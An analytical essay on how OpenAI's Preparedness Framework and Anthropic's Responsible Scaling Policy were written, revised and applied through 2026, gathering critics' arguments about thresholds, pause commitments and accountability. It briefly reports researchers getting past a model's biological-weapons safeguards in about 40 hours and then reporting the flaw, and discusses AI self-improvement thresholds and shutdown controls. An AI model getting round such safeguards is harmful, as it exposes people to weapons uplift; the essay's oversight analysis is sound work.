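The effect of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends heavily on where the company puts the threshold. The first version, a beta from December 2023, had four risk levels, from Low to Critical, for each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would test its models at least every time effective training compute doubled. If a model was still rated High after safeguards, OpenAI wouldn't deploy it. If it was still rated Critical, OpenAI would stop developing it until safeguards had reduced the risk.

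Zach Stein-Perlman, who shared the framework on LessWrong, called its release a good day for AI safety, but mostly retracted his praise a day later. He still liked the structure, but thought a system could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. In cybersecurity, for example, a model could qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting flaws of every severity "across all software projects, without human intervention". A model that fell slightly short of this would be extremely dangerous, but the rule about stopping development wouldn't apply to it. He also noted that OpenAI had no real equivalent of Anthropic's safety buffer.

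Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was pleased that the framework existed but thought its Critical thresholds seemed too high. Orpheus16's *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praised OpenAI's openness to feedback and suggested that the autonomy thresholds might be too high.

OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. The new version kept only the High and Critical levels and tracked three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the clearer biological and chemical thresholds but judged version 2 a step backwards overall.

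Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework. As far as he could tell, the technical reason was that OpenAI now covered only harms that were instantaneous or impossible to remedy, a condition that Meta had proposed first. He thought this condition didn't justify removing persuasion, because people persuaded by an AI might not want to undo the harm. OpenAI had also moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics and removed the explicit mention of unknown unknowns. It would now revise the framework when new dangers became known. Mowshowitz answered that the old category was meant to prepare for dangers before anyone could identify them.

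Under one of the new thresholds, a model could count as Critical for self-improvement if it produced a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. That is about four weeks per generation. Mowshowitz also calculated that at least three more generations would have passed by the time OpenAI could confirm several months of this pace. OpenAI's other test for the same level, a superhuman AI research scientist, could trigger sooner, but he thought that threshold was also far too high.

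In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman was more positive about the new version, saying that it connected tests to safeguards more sensibly than the old one. But he didn't consider it much of a commitment, because OpenAI mostly hadn't said how sure it had to be that the safeguards would work.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training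 as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold was therefore low enough for a real model to reach, and OpenAI slowed down more than three weeks before it was sure that Astra had reached it. That is better than many critics expected. But the timing problem Vaniver raised was real too, since OpenAI was tightening security around a model it had already built. Mowshowitz had predicted in 2025 that OpenAI's plan for models above its thresholds was to add safeguards and release them. The delay shows that OpenAI's tests could change what the company did, but not that the safeguards, which Stein-Perlman had found the weakest part of the framework, are good enough.

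Version 2 still appears to be in force, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI was rewriting it by mid-August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 18 November the company published safeguards for research, internal use and public release (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). They include training models without an internet connection and the ability to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It is unclear whether they replace any part of version 2.

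## Is a policy that its author can rewrite a commitment?

Even a good test does little if the company can change what it has to do when a model fails. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka distinguished a document that states what a company expects to do from one that binds it. He thought people were treating RSPs as binding ("no-take-backsies"), and that this would make them less informative. A company that can't take anything back has good reason to promise very little and to leave its leaders' real views on the trade-offs out of the text.

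He saw this as the reason for the biggest gap in Anthropic's first policy, the missing rules for ASL-4. Anthropic had promised to write them by the time it reached ASL-3. Greenblatt called the promise an IOU on the most important questions and thought it was probably acceptable. Habryka also called it an IOU but was much more concerned about it. Greenblatt thought one document could hold both firm rules for the near future and a tentative guess about ASL-4. He also thought it was mostly good for a company to face some consequences for weakening its policy.

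### Did Anthropic pay the IOU?

Greenblatt gave a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 evaluations and some specific-sounding safeguards within two years, provided that nothing triggered ASL-3 in that time. Habryka roughly agreed with the number but worried about the other 40%. In that case, the policy would have reduced criticism of Anthropic and won it the support of leading people in AI safety, but Anthropic would never have delivered the important part. He expected that by then too many careers would depend on good relations with AI companies for anyone to object effectively. Greenblatt was more hopeful that METR, Anthropic's own staff and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission from profit motives, would hold Anthropic to its commitments.

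The forecast never got a clean test. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, about nineteen months into the two years, so Greenblatt's condition failed. Still, it's possible to check how much of the IOU Anthropic had paid by then. It had written three thresholds for more dangerous models:

- CBRN-4: the model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
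- AI R&D-4: the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.
- AI R&D-5: the model could dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems scale up.

The safeguards were specified in much less detail. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to write a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. For the other two, people generally understood the policy to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, but GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. On 31 March 2025, at most two months before the IOU came due, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the evaluations for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't naturally fall into levels.

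That is a reasonable explanation, but Anthropic still dropped part of what it had committed to do. It had described the dangerous abilities without deciding how it would test for them or, in most cases, what it would do about them. Greenblatt's forecast would probably have failed even without the condition.

### How the text changed

METR's 2023 post suggested that companies include an escape clause in case careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. The clause would let a company keep scaling if it thought the risks from others were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

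The first version of Anthropic's policy had a much narrower exception than the second. According to GovAI, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would help defend against it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards wouldn't have qualified. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government. GovAI concludes that all of the old policy's commitments were conditional in principle. That is a fair description of the 2024 text, but a much less fair one of the version people were arguing about in 2023.

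The April Fools' post *OMMC Announces RIP* appeared between those versions. The fictional Omnicide Machine Manufacturing Corporation announces a "Responsible Increase Policy" for its increasingly deadly products, with danger levels that parody Anthropic's. Its "firm commitments" are mostly hopes and aspirations, and the company worries that too much caution might let somebody else end the world first. The joke is partly about vague wording, but mainly about the idea that publishing a policy makes it acceptable to build the machine.

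*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* opens with Anthropic's announcement of the October 2024 rewrite, which the company presented as more flexible while keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also removed the fixed sixfold safety buffer because it didn't think the science of evaluations was good enough to determine how large a buffer should be. One forum reader objected that this weakened the "if" in the if-then commitments. The reader had never thought the old policy imposed real constraints, but thought it had at least aimed for conditions that depended on the results of particular tests.

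Anthropic also admitted to some lapses under the first version. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and, in one area, used tests that weren't designed to establish the promised buffer. It judged that these lapses had added little risk. The new version allowed six months between evaluations instead of three, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work.

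The table shows the revisions up to July 2026, mainly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | Arguments replace preset tests; wider escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance |
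| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop any sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | No pause commitment; Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI-driven research; Anthropic notes that it may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
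| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI-driven research; fewer staff may see fully unredacted Risk Reports |

### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, opens by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace.

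The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections among its own plans and moved security against theft by state-level attackers to the industry recommendations. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards but could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

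Part of the conditional pause remains. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse.

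In place of the old commitment, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic's case for continuing relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

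### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he is excited about the new policy and rejects the common view that the rewrite was a sad necessity.

His most important argument is that the old promises distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If the company had declared that a model met CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company and, he thought, do the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked these abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But such pressure could matter in decisions like the one Anthropic made two weeks before version 3.0, when it found that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet the lower AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic admitted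 that ruling this threshold out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like.

Karnofsky also argues that ASL-4 security was out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed attackers by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope the company didn't cross the thresholds that soon.

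Karnofsky says he wanted RSPs to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that he never aimed for a unilateral pause. He thinks METR's escape clause relied on the mistaken assumption that a company would cross a clear line and sound the alarm. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused during it would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, but doesn't trust anyone to specify that situation in advance.

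A commenter questioned Karnofsky's consistency, citing an earlier report in which he had described companies delaying development if safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky pointed to a passage on escape clauses in the same report. His own record seems fairly consistent, but that doesn't establish what Anthropic had told people.

He does credit the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for help with chemical and biological weapons than he thinks they otherwise would have been. The work required researchers, product teams and outside partners, many of whom had other priorities, and the policy made it a public goal that the company's leaders supported. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Habryka doubted that the safeguards would do more than slightly inconvenience a serious attacker, but other commenters pointed out that his main example involved a chemical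 weapon, which the safeguards didn't cover at the time. Researchers in the thread said they had later got past the biological safeguards with around 40 hours of work and reported the flaw, which was then fixed.

Karnofsky concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He thinks the fear of embarrassment motivated people more than the threat of a pause did, so the Roadmap should keep most of the benefit. This is hard to judge from one success, because both pressures were present during the ASL-3 work.

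### What Anthropic's staff had said

Habryka replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Some had also said they were ready to pause if they couldn't make the company secure against state-backed hackers. He had told them that this level of security was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it, but they had dismissed him. He exempted Karnofsky from the complaint.

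Habryka's main written example was an exchange with Hubinger. A critic had complained that Anthropic's RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause, and Hubinger had answered that the conditions were very clear and the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. In 2026 Hubinger said he had only been describing the text as it stood, and that whether Anthropic might change it was a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

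Hubinger is right about what the text said. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and they can't learn that from an answer that depends on Anthropic not changing the rules. Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, thought this exchange was a poor example but largely accepted the wider complaint. He said the first version and many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

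One commenter, probably Greenblatt, told Habryka that his view of RSPs had "aged better than mine", but still disagreed with significant parts of what Habryka was now saying. Greenblatt had already written, in a review of the 2023 dialogue, that he wished he had said companies probably wouldn't pause unilaterally. He thought the hope for voluntary RSPs had to be that they would build consensus or motivate work on safeguards.

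Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. He credited Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of waiting until it needed to break the rule. But he objected to employees saying Anthropic was "committed" to the new measures, and thought "intending" was the honest word. Karnofsky had complained that people treated any loosening of an RSP as dishonourable. Mowshowitz thought that reaction was what enforced RSPs, since companies faced no other penalty for breaking a voluntary promise.

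Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thought Anthropic should pause just because its old policy required it. Habryka thought the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should still be held accountable for having made the promise. This seems the most sensible position, since a mistaken promise is still a promise, and the people who supported Anthropic because of it can't take back their support.

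GovAI researchers were rather negative about the revised policy at first but became more positive. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would pause. They prefer an honest statement of its limits to a rule it wouldn't follow, and they value the Risk Reports, especially because they cover internal models. Their main concerns are that Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work and that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as guaranteeing a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

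### Version 3 in use

The threshold for AI-driven research soon became the main test of the new policy. By version 3.4, one way to meet it was for Anthropic to see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. This also required that AI was plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and that further acceleration was likely. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold scale-up, doubling the rate means two normal years' progress in one year, or an 81-fold scale-up. The July revision excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up progress compared with what it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had proved difficult to define.

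Doubling researchers' productivity would not by itself meet the threshold, because twice the research input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. An earlier filing had said only that it might imminently do so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new filing, in which Anthropic based its claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction.

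This gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement. According to GovAI, the version 3.0 threshold used Anthropic's earlier definition of AI R&D-5, one of the two thresholds he said would have been so damaging to declare. Anthropic declared that it had met the successor to the version 3.0 threshold, which had no automatic pause attached. But it did so in a securities filing, where leaving out something important carries legal risks that leaving it out of an RSP doesn't, so the softer policy may not fully explain the declaration.

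The consequences are milder than under the old policy. Anthropic must pursue its Roadmap goals, and must get an outside review when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that meets the threshold. The review requirement may not apply yet if Anthropic still thinks no existing model qualifies. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's own fall short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's original filing in October as saying that it would not slow the frontier on its own. He also took its core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI, which is what the threshold is supposed to catch.
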